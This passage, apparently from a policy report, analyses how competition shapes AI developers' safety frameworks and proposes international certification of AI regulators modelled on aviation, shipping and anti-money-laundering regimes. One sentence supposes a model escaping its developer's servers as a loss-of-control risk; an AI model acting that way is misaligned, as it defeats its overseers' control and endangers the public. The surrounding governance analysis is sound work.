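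Changing one number in the two-firm game shows why the last condition matters. Suppose customers learn about carelessness, so a firm that cuts corners alone earns 5 instead of 8. Each firm now prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, because it earns 6 rather than 5, but still prefers to cut corners if its rival does, because it earns 4 rather than 2. Good evidence that the other firm is careful is now enough to keep each firm careful without a penalty, and an audited standard could provide that evidence.

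The paper left open whether the same reasoning applies when governments lead development and what standards bodies should do when the competing companies are in different countries. More recent evidence comes from developers' promises and actions.

### What company frameworks allow when rivals are less careful

The leading developers' safety frameworks increasingly make their promises depend on what other companies do.

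| Framework | What a rival's behaviour could change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development, after consulting governments |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Nothing; OpenAI set fixed limits on the risk of models it would release or develop further |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
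| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 onwards | Anthropic follows its own plans regardless, but commits to its stricter recommendations only in certain competitive situations |

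OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. The requirement to stay more protective is weak because the least careful developer sets the reference point. If that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the requirement.

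Anthropic's change was larger. Its original policy (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The 2026 rewrite replaced this promise. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

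Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company weakened a commitment because it expected this problem, which it acknowledges had not yet arisen.

The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until it can match or exceed their overall risk reduction. The requirement does not cover the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly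 consider pausing.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The new policy has some advantages over the old one, including regular risk reports that outsiders review, but those reviews don't replace a promise to stop when the risk is too high.

Developers defend competitor clauses by comparing the harm their own model adds with the harm that rivals' models already make possible. This reasoning works best for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one chatbot, blocking those instructions in another protects fewer people. It works less well for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developer's servers adds to the danger from the first. A standard could permit the comparison for some kinds of misuse but forbid it for containment and shutdown.

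A common standard could also make these conditional promises more useful. Anthropic expects it often won't know enough about rivals to tell whether its competitor commitments apply. If every developer had to pass the same independent assessment, the results could provide the missing information. Anthropic would then have to match its careful rivals, and OpenAI would find it harder to justify lower safeguards.

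OpenAI's clause may not last. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it allows them to weaken those frameworks as long as they publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

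### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. That is 60% of the signatories, but the commitments achieved less than this figure suggests. In its progress report, OpenAI (2025) cited a framework it had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also published theirs before signing. Nine of the other 17 companies produced a framework, and some of those might have done so anyway. Publishing a framework also didn't guarantee its quality, since the median company later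 scored 18% in the study of frameworks described earlier.

The promise to hold back dangerous models is harder to check, because outsiders rarely learn about a model that a company decided not to build. A company's promise to stop if its own risks are too high is also hard to reconcile with the newer competitor clauses, which allow it to continue if a rival does.

There is some evidence of pressure on testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI attributed the change partly to better automated tests, which could shorten testing without making it worse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused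 Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google said it was keeping them.

Most signatories met the deadline for publishing a framework. Their record is weakest on the promises that could have required a company to give up a profitable release, and no independent body checked whether those promises were kept.

### Why developers are asking for rules that bind their rivals

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways to pace automated AI development, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic alone to the first step, which gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The second step adds common safety standards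 and limits on the speed of development, and requires coordination within democracies. The third step extends coordination to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

The follow-up essay on 30 November shows how much competition can shorten a safety delay. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. For a law that binds everyone, Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The company would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

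On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and perplexity could serve as a common measure. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would stop cautious developers from falling behind. Constantin points out that their post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

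These proposals fit the two-firm game, but they don't prove that developers are trapped in it. Some developers have recently paused or delayed work on their own. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to ruin the company.

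Amodei also thinks that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that rivals then become more interested in those practices. This is an insider's account without figures, and the method can only work for practices that recruits can see.

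Critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies may want to secure their position and block new competitors. Sacks had earlier told the developers to slow down without asking for anything in return, and preferred product liability to an approval system (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

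Liability works like the penalty in the game, and it saves a regulator from writing detailed rules in advance. But it deters a company only if victims can trace the harm to its model and the company can pay. A very large cyberattack might cost more than the company is worth, and liability would apply only after the damage had happened.

Evidence supports the concern about incumbents. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. In the first week, sites serving EU residents cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely.

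A safety standard could have a similar effect, because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. A €5 million assessment is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion and 50% for one that earns €10 million. Anthropic's policy recommends avoiding unnecessary burdens on smaller developers. A better rule would depend on what a model can do, since a small company can also release a dangerous model. Publicly funded testing could reduce the cost for small companies that have to comply.

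Who controls the standard also matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have explored setting up a body modelled on the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when the company proposing a slowdown is ahead of its competitors. A public regulator oversees the financial self-regulator, and the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. Without similar oversight and compulsory membership, an AI body could write rules that suit its founders, and any developer that disliked the rules could leave.

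The companies probably have both motives, and a standard can be good whichever motive is stronger. Governments can judge a proposal by whether its costs fall on the largest developers, whether outsiders can change the text and whether a new company can pass the tests.

### When strict markets pull standards up

Competition can also strengthen rules. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel compared rules on car emissions, food safety and chemicals and found that trade often spread the stricter ones. For decades, US law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the federal limits, and let other states adopt California's. Carmakers wanted to sell in California's large market, so they designed cars to meet its rules. Once they had paid for cleaner technology, they had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere. Vogel called this the California effect.

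Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains how the EU does something similar. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules and customers who can't easily move abroad. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe. Bradford's cases include chemicals and data protection. Like Vogel's, they are case studies, so they are better evidence of how strict rules can spread than of how often this happens.

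Prakash and Potoski (2006) tested the idea on a larger group of 108 countries over seven years, examining whether trade affected the number of ISO 14001 environmental certificates. Exporting a lot didn't by itself increase adoption. Countries adopted the standard more when their main export markets had adopted it, which suggests that trade can spread either good or bad practices depending on who is buying. But the study counted certificates, which don't guarantee less pollution.

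However, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) found that, in a sample of more than 100 developing countries from 1985 to 2002, countries tended to lower their labour standards when others did. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the text of the law. A government could similarly keep a strict AI law for show while cutting the budget for inspectors, and treaty members would not detect this if they compared only the wording of their laws.

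For AI, the direction probably depends on the requirement.

| Requirement | Who would notice if a company ignored it? | Can the company comply in only one country? | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error rate in a triage assistant | Hospitals that test it | Yes, by selling different versions | Upward where buyers run tests |
| Filters against harmful answers | Users and researchers | Yes, by changing settings by location | Strict rules may stay local |
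| Security of model weights | Often nobody until a theft | Hardly, because one stolen copy is enough | Upward if a large market requires it; otherwise downward |
| Checks before internal use | Mainly the company's staff | Yes, by moving the work elsewhere | Downward unless the home country acts |

Markets with strict rules are therefore most likely to influence how a company builds and protects a model that it sells everywhere. They have much less influence over models that the company uses only internally, because buyers in Europe cannot refuse a product that is not offered to them.

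### How a standard can reduce safety

Even a standard that every competitor follows can do harm, for example if companies treat the minimum as a target. Suppose three triage assistants miss 0.2%, 0.8% and 3% of emergencies, and a new standard sets a limit of 1%. The firm that misses 3% has to improve, but the firm that misses 0.2% may decide that its extra work no longer gives it an advantage, because all three products now carry the same label.

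Car safety tests show that manufacturers may improve only what a test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, introduced a crash test in which the driver's side of the front hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough for a good rating, and most protected the passenger less well than the driver.

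Standards can reduce this problem if they call for published measurements instead of a simple pass. A hospital could then reward the firm whose system misses only 0.2% of emergencies. Secret test cases also help.

Negotiators may also weaken the text until enough countries accept it. Since 13 of SC 42's 48 participating members can block a draft, a standard may be only as strict as the 36th most willing country will accept, even if the other 35 would accept a much stricter one. A weak international standard can also expose a country with stricter product rules to a trade complaint.

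One remedy is to include several levels in the same standard. The main international standard on functional safety has four, and designers choose one according to how much risk the equipment must reduce. A frontier AI standard could use levels for the security of model weights, from protection against ordinary criminals to protection against well-funded states. Countries could then agree on how to test each level, even if some required a higher level than others.

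A certificate can also make other people less careful. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The company hid the material from auditors, who announced their visits in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Surgeons and patients had little reason to suspect a product with the required European certificate.

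An honest certificate can have a similar effect. Suppose a triage assistant misses 1% of emergencies and nurses catch 80% of those mistakes, so 0.2% of emergencies go unnoticed. To get a certificate, the firm cuts the assistant's misses to 0.5%. But the nurses trust the certified product more and now catch only half of its mistakes, so 0.25% of emergencies go unnoticed, slightly more than before. Testing the nurses and the assistant together, as the medical device principles recommend, would reveal the problem. A standard could also require the certificate to state what share of emergencies the assistant still misses.

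## Enforcing a standard across borders

A country with strict AI rules may lose business to a country with lax ones. It can't inspect or fine the other country's regulator, but it can refuse to buy the other country's products. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this power to enforce safety standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets a common standard, and those countries would bar imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries. The paper calls this jurisdictional certification because the certificate goes to a jurisdiction (a place with its own laws and regulators) rather than a company.

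### How certifying countries would work

| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The organisation, working with national regulators, companies and researchers |
| Inspecting companies | The national regulator, or the organisation's staff if a country asks for them |
| Inspecting countries | The organisation |
| Punishing a company | Its home government |
| Punishing a country | Other governments, through their import and export laws |

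The organisation would examine a country's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them. Trager and colleagues describe one possible standard, under which every certified country would require three licences. The first would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations. The second would cover the companies that train these models, which would have to show good security and a record of following the rules. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, which would help to enforce the other two licences because a developer hiding from its regulator would struggle to find enough chips.

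The import ban would apply to a product's components as well as the product itself. Suppose the firm that sells the hospital triage assistant is in a certified country, but the developer of the underlying model is not. Hospitals in certified countries could not buy the assistant until the firm switched to a model from a certified country. The developer would lose a customer, which would give its government a reason to improve oversight.

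Certified countries could also stop selling specialised AI chips to uncertified ones. A certificate would not guarantee access to chips, because governments could still refuse a sale for other reasons.

In the stricter version of the plan, a country must write these trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments often leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker, because they would lose trade too. If the bans are already law, exclusion is automatic, and governments must act to prevent it. The stricter version would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one major market could lead others to leave.

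National regulators would inspect the leading developers, partly because a government might use international inspections to learn trade secrets about how a rival country's companies train their models. The organisation's board could reserve some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and others for the rest of the world. The paper leaves the organisation's legal form open and notes that several standard-setting bodies, including ISO, began without a treaty.

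It says much less about how a country would lose its certificate. A country must "achieve and maintain full compliance", and *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, gives lax rules and poor enforcement as reasons for failure. Neither text sets out a warning, a period for corrections or an appeal. A workable scheme would need all three, because a sudden ban could cut hospitals off from software they use every day.

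Trager and colleagues confined the plan to civilian AI partly because private companies were doing most of the advanced work. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Civilian industries also offered working models of international regulation, while arms control is slow and often fails. The plan excludes only AI built under the direct authority of a state for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A private developer's general-purpose model would therefore probably count as civilian even if an army later bought access to it.

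### What exclusion would cost a company

Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, of which 30 comes from markets that require certification, and keeps 40% of its revenue as profit. Exclusion from those markets would cost it 12 in profit. If compliance costs 5, the firm does better by complying when the chance of being excluded for not complying is above about 42% (5 ÷ 12).

| Revenue from certified markets | Profit at stake | Chance of exclusion above which compliance pays |
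|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | None; compliance always costs more |
| 30 | 12 | 42% |
| 60 | 24 | 21% |
| 90 | 36 | 14% |

With these numbers, even the certainty of exclusion would not persuade the firm to comply unless certified markets brought in more than 12.5 of its revenue. A scheme that began with a few small countries would therefore have little effect on a developer that sells mainly elsewhere.

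In the calculation, exclusion is a penalty for the firm's own conduct, but under jurisdictional certification it depends on the whole country. Suppose the country has ten such firms, and one firm's carelessness raises the chance of losing the certificate by 10 percentage points. That firm saves 5 and expects to lose only 1.2, so it stays careless. But the ten firms together expect to lose 12. This threat to the country's exports gives a government that cares about the whole industry a good reason to make the firm comply. As in the two-firm game, it can do so with a fine.

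A careful firm can therefore also lose its foreign customers because of other firms in its country. It might respond by lobbying for better inspections at home, as the plan intends, or by moving to a certified country.

### Three existing systems

The plan borrows from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

| | Aviation | Shipping | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
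| Who checks countries | ICAO, and some countries separately | IMO | Experts from other countries |
| What a bad result can lead to | Limits on the country's airlines abroad | More inspections and delays for its ships | Public listing, and more caution from banks |
| Who applies the penalty | Other countries' aviation authorities | Port authorities | Governments, banks and investors |

In all three cases, other countries or private companies apply the penalty, and the international body mainly supplies rules and information. The evidence on whether this changes conduct varies by case.

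### Aviation: audits and downgrades

ICAO's auditors ask up to 790 questions about a country's aviation laws, staff, inspections and accident investigations. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 62.5% in 2014 and 68.7% in 2024 for 159 countries. In repeat audits, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15.

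Countries improved their rules more than their enforcement. Average scores for laws, regulations, organisation, staff qualifications and technical guidance rose by 9.6 points. Scores for licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems rose by an average of only 3.7 points, and fixing safety problems still had the lowest score in 2024, at 57%. An AI organisation should therefore publish separate scores for laws and enforcement, because a single average could make a country with good laws but little enforcement look adequate.

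The scores are also only loosely connected to safety, because the same score can reflect dangerous gaps in one country and missing paperwork in another. Nigeria raised its score from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. New Zealand also scored 70% in its 2025 audit, but the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported that the auditors found no significant safety issues.

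Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. ICAO's audits can't explain most of that improvement, since they began only in 1999. ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures.

The United States adds its own penalty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with US airlines. It rates countries that meet ICAO standards Category 1 and the rest Category 2. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights under closer supervision, but can add flights only by hiring aircraft and crew from an approved airline.

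In the programme's early assessments, two-thirds of authorities had deficiencies. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, according to an FAA policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). The FAA presents this as broad evidence that the programme works, but the two figures cover different groups of countries. The FAA removes countries from its list after a period without relevant flights or contact, and a country with poor oversight is less likely to have airlines that fly to the United States.

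Mexico provides clearer evidence that a downgrade can push a government to act. The FAA downgraded it in May 2021 and restored its top rating, Category 1, in September 2023, after several visits from American experts to help, according to FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). But the improvement may not have lasted. El Financiero's *EU evalúa de nuevo a la AFAC* (2026) reported in August that budget cuts and a shortage of qualified staff had revived the threat of a downgrade. The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reported that an American audit then found 21 gaps to fix by December. Mexico has kept Category 1 for now, with the final decision expected in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). To avoid a second downgrade, the government gave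 its aviation authority more money and 100 new employees, according to airliners.de's *FAA-Herabstufung*.

The same penalty took much longer to work in Thailand, which lost its top rating in 2015 and regained it in April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). A government may tolerate the loss of a few possible routes for years. In the earlier example, if a downgraded AI firm kept its existing customers and lost only new ones worth 3 in profit, it would not spend 5 on compliance. A freeze would affect a firm more if it expected its foreign sales to double.

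The FAA's procedure could fill the gap in the 2023 plan. The FAA can raise concerns informally before reassessing a country, and it gives the country a chance to correct any faults the assessors find. Both sides sign a record of the remaining problems. A downgraded country receives a plan for fixing them and can ask for another assessment when it is ready. If the same procedure were used for AI, hospitals could keep their existing software during this process while developers in the downgraded country lost the right to sign new foreign customers.

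But an AI organisation would need to inspect countries much more often than ICAO does. ICAO carried out 36 general audits between 2022 and 2024, and at that rate auditing all 193 members once would take 16 years. Countries can also delay their audits. *USOAP Insight* (ICAO, 2026) records 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025, and ICAO's new head of monitoring saw a need to consider time limits on old results. An AI certificate should expire after a year or two, so that a government couldn't keep it by postponing inspections.

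### Shipping: inspecting the product as well as the country

IMO's audits of its members have been compulsory since 2016, but port inspectors can also check for themselves whether a ship is safe. Under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum, European countries and Canada share their inspection results. They detain ships with serious faults and can ban those they detain repeatedly. They also publish lists that rank countries of registration by how often inspectors detain their ships, and they inspect ships from badly ranked countries more often.

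About 9.5% of inspections under the memorandum led to a detention in 2000, compared with about 4% in recent years. This suggests that ships have become safer, although the countries changed how they choose ships for inspection in 2011. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) provide better evidence because they followed the same ships over time. Across more than 4,000 inspections by Swedish authorities, the number of faults fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. The study counted only faults that inspectors reported, so it can't show how much accidents fell.

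Owners can partly escape the system by registering a ship in another country or avoiding ports with strict inspections. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of Western sanctions do both. A ban on uncertified AI could similarly create a separate market among countries outside the scheme, where the least careful developers would face no checks.

The shipping system works because inspectors examine both countries and ships. A well-run registry can still include a dangerous ship, which a port inspector may catch. An AI organisation that certified only governments would have no equivalent check. National AI safety institutes could provide one by testing a sample of models from certified countries and reporting any that should not have passed.

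### Money laundering: lists that frighten banks

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its recommendations. Experts from other countries assess whether a country's laws match FATF's 40 recommendations and whether its authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes, such as seizing criminals' money. FATF then publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst cases. It asks members to take special measures only against blacklisted countries, but banks often become more cautious about greylisted ones too.

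In a study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows to emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The study tried to account for other problems in those countries, but some of the drop may still reflect them. Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to bring their laws against terrorist financing up to FATF's standard, partly because of pressure from financial markets.

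In 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under FATF's 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But Trager and colleagues note that nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so FATF's effect on the crime itself is hard to measure.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow FATF's rules, which require them to establish who their customers are. Posing as customers who wanted to hide their identity, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. FATF had put heavy pressure on the havens, while the United States, one of its most powerful members, had much less to fear from being listed.

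For AI, this suggests that public listing could persuade many governments to pass laws quickly, even before anyone introduced an import ban. The organisation would still have to test enforcement directly, for example by asking data centres to rent chips to an invented company without a licence.

Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their aims, except those governing trade and finance. Trager and colleagues take this as support for linking AI safety to trade. However, trade treaties may succeed because every member gains from selling more, and a safety rule enforced by blocking trade does not offer the same gain. The review also found that enforcement provisions might make other treaties more effective, which is stronger support for the plan.

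### Models that don't pass through a port

A person in a certified country can use a foreign chatbot without any goods crossing the border, so customs officers cannot stop it as they could a car. Governments could instead forbid companies to buy access to uncertified models, and require app stores, payment firms and cloud providers to stop serving the models' developers. These measures would reach hospitals and banks, which have contracts and auditors. They would not stop someone who disguised their location and paid in cryptocurrency, so they would do more to reduce a developer's income than to prevent misuse.

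Import rules are even harder to enforce for goods made with AI. If an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car seat or write some of the car's software, the finished car would look the same. Trager and colleagues suggest import rules for any AI involved in developing a product, which would require reliable records from every supplier. The forestry industry tracks wood this way, but a sawmill has to buy timber from someone, whereas an engineer can use a chatbot without telling anyone. Limiting the ban to AI that runs inside a product or service would be more practical, because an inspector could at least ask to see the system.

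Once people have copied an open-weight model, regulators have no exporter to punish. Its developer may also earn little from foreign customers, so it would have almost nothing at stake in the earlier calculation. The only reliable time to control the model is before release, when the developer's own regulator can still require tests. If the developer is in an uncertified country, the remaining tools are limits on its supply of chips and rules for companies that use its models commercially. Chip limits don't affect a model that is already public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

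### Would trade law allow the ban?

Trager and colleagues argue that WTO law would probably allow countries to enforce a safety standard through trade restrictions. WTO agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse to protect their own industry. A restriction may also have to be necessary. To decide whether it is, judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much trade it blocks, then ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

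Whether an importing country can justify banning an AI system because of its origin could depend on the product. If the country can test a triage assistant on past patients' records, a ban based only on where the developer trained the model looks hard to justify. For a frontier model, the main danger may come from the theft of its weights or from experiments before release. No test of the finished product would reveal these risks, so a ban based on the home country's oversight would be easier to justify.

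An American ban on shrimp imports is a closer precedent than any the paper discusses. To protect sea turtles, the United States barred shrimp from countries it had not certified, even if the boat that caught them had used the right equipment. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but ruled against how the United States had applied the ban, because it had pressed other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness, and the revised ban survived a challenge from Malaysia in 2001.

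A ban on uncertified AI would have a better chance if its member countries did the same, offering negotiations to every exporting country and accepting different laws that achieve similar results. They may also have to let a careful company in an uncertified country apply for its own inspection. That would be fairer but would weaken the ban, because the company could keep its foreign customers without pressing its government to improve.

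The paper also relies on exceptions for national security. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that judges can review a government's use of the exception for wars and other international emergencies. A permanent safety rule for chatbots might not qualify for that exception. The duty to use international standards could help defend such a rule, but only if the organisation that wrote the standard was open to all WTO members, so a small group of countries would have a weaker case.

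### Powerful countries and poor ones

Exclusion works best against a country that needs foreign markets more than those markets need it. Mexico's airlines need American airports, but a country that refused all American AI models would deprive its own companies of some of the best available. The United States and China, the governments whose oversight matters most, are therefore the hardest to pressure. FATF's weaker influence on American firms is an example of the same problem in finance.

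Trager and colleagues would give leading countries influential seats on the board and let a smaller group start without the others. The seats make joining more attractive but don't remove the objection, particularly while the American president rejects global control of AI. A group that included the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada could still influence American developers, which earn money in those markets. In the earlier calculation, a developer that made 30% of its revenue there would have a reason to support certification at home. But the group would have to be willing to block products that its own voters and companies use, and the developer would know how difficult that would be. If the developer didn't expect the group to act, it would put the probability of being blocked near zero, and the threat would have little effect however much profit was at stake.

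Poor countries may want to comply but lack the staff. In ICAO's 2024 figures, the average score for fixing safety problems was 36% in western and central Africa and 70% in Europe and the North Atlantic. If an AI scheme produced similar results, many African developers could lose customers and access to chips, even if their products were safe, because their governments had too few inspectors.

The plan's main answer is to let the organisation inspect companies on a country's behalf, while the country keeps the power to punish them. Aviation shows that such help can work. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO brought in experts from four countries to train the country's staff, and Kyrgyzstan resolved a serious safety concern. The help must be free or cheap, and the requirements should match what a country does. A country with no large data centres or frontier developers shouldn't need a specialised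 agency to get a certificate. A short law on reporting large chip purchases and a contact point for incidents might be enough.

### Military projects

Civilian certification does not stop a government from training a dangerous model in a military laboratory. The government might also move a civilian project under its defence ministry to escape inspection. Trager and colleagues expect some indirect benefit, because armed forces buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers and may adopt civilian safety practices. Experience with civilian inspections could also help negotiators design a military agreement later.

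Careful drafting can reduce the loophole. The exemption could apply to a particular project and end once anyone offers the model for civilian use. The data-centre licence could still cover a commercial site that rents some of its chips to an army, with a confidential record of how many chips are set aside for military use. But governments would need an arms-control agreement to restrain secret projects in their own buildings. The gap also affects civilian rules, since a country that fears a rival's military programme may be reluctant to slow its own companies.

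### What has changed since 2023

The overall design has stayed the same. Harack's 2024 presentation, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes "basic" enforcement, in which countries choose whether to restrict trade, from "strong" enforcement, in which bans are compulsory. It also lists not needing a treaty as one of the plan's advantages.

The example threshold of 10²⁴ operations is out of date. The EU now presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, and California's frontier law starts at 10²⁶. A lower threshold would cover many developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, leaving inspectors less time for the most capable ones. The organisation would need to be able to change the threshold without every member having to amend its laws.

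Wasil and colleagues (2024) compared ten ways for countries to detect one another's unauthorised training runs or data centres, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections. Several don't depend on the inspected government's cooperation, so they could help the organisation verify a regulator's claim that it had licensed every large data centre. The 2023 paper left this verification mostly to national authorities and an optional register of chips.

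The export half of the plan has been partly tried. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips. It placed few limits on 18 close allies, capped sales to most other countries and kept strict controls on rivals such as China. It also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, a new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule showed that a government could write country-based controls into law, but it sorted countries mainly by their relations with the United States, not by an independent assessment of their AI oversight. The decision to withdraw it also shows the risk of relying on one country's export policy.

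No government has yet adopted the import ban, and the Technology Stability Board that Canada proposes would start with evaluations of models. Governments could first try the least controversial part of the 2023 plan, which is to review one another's AI regulators and publish the results without any trade penalty. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration could begin by checking whether each regulator can find and inspect every large data centre in its territory. If two review teams reached different conclusions about the same country, the governments would know that the standard was not yet precise enough to justify blocking exports.
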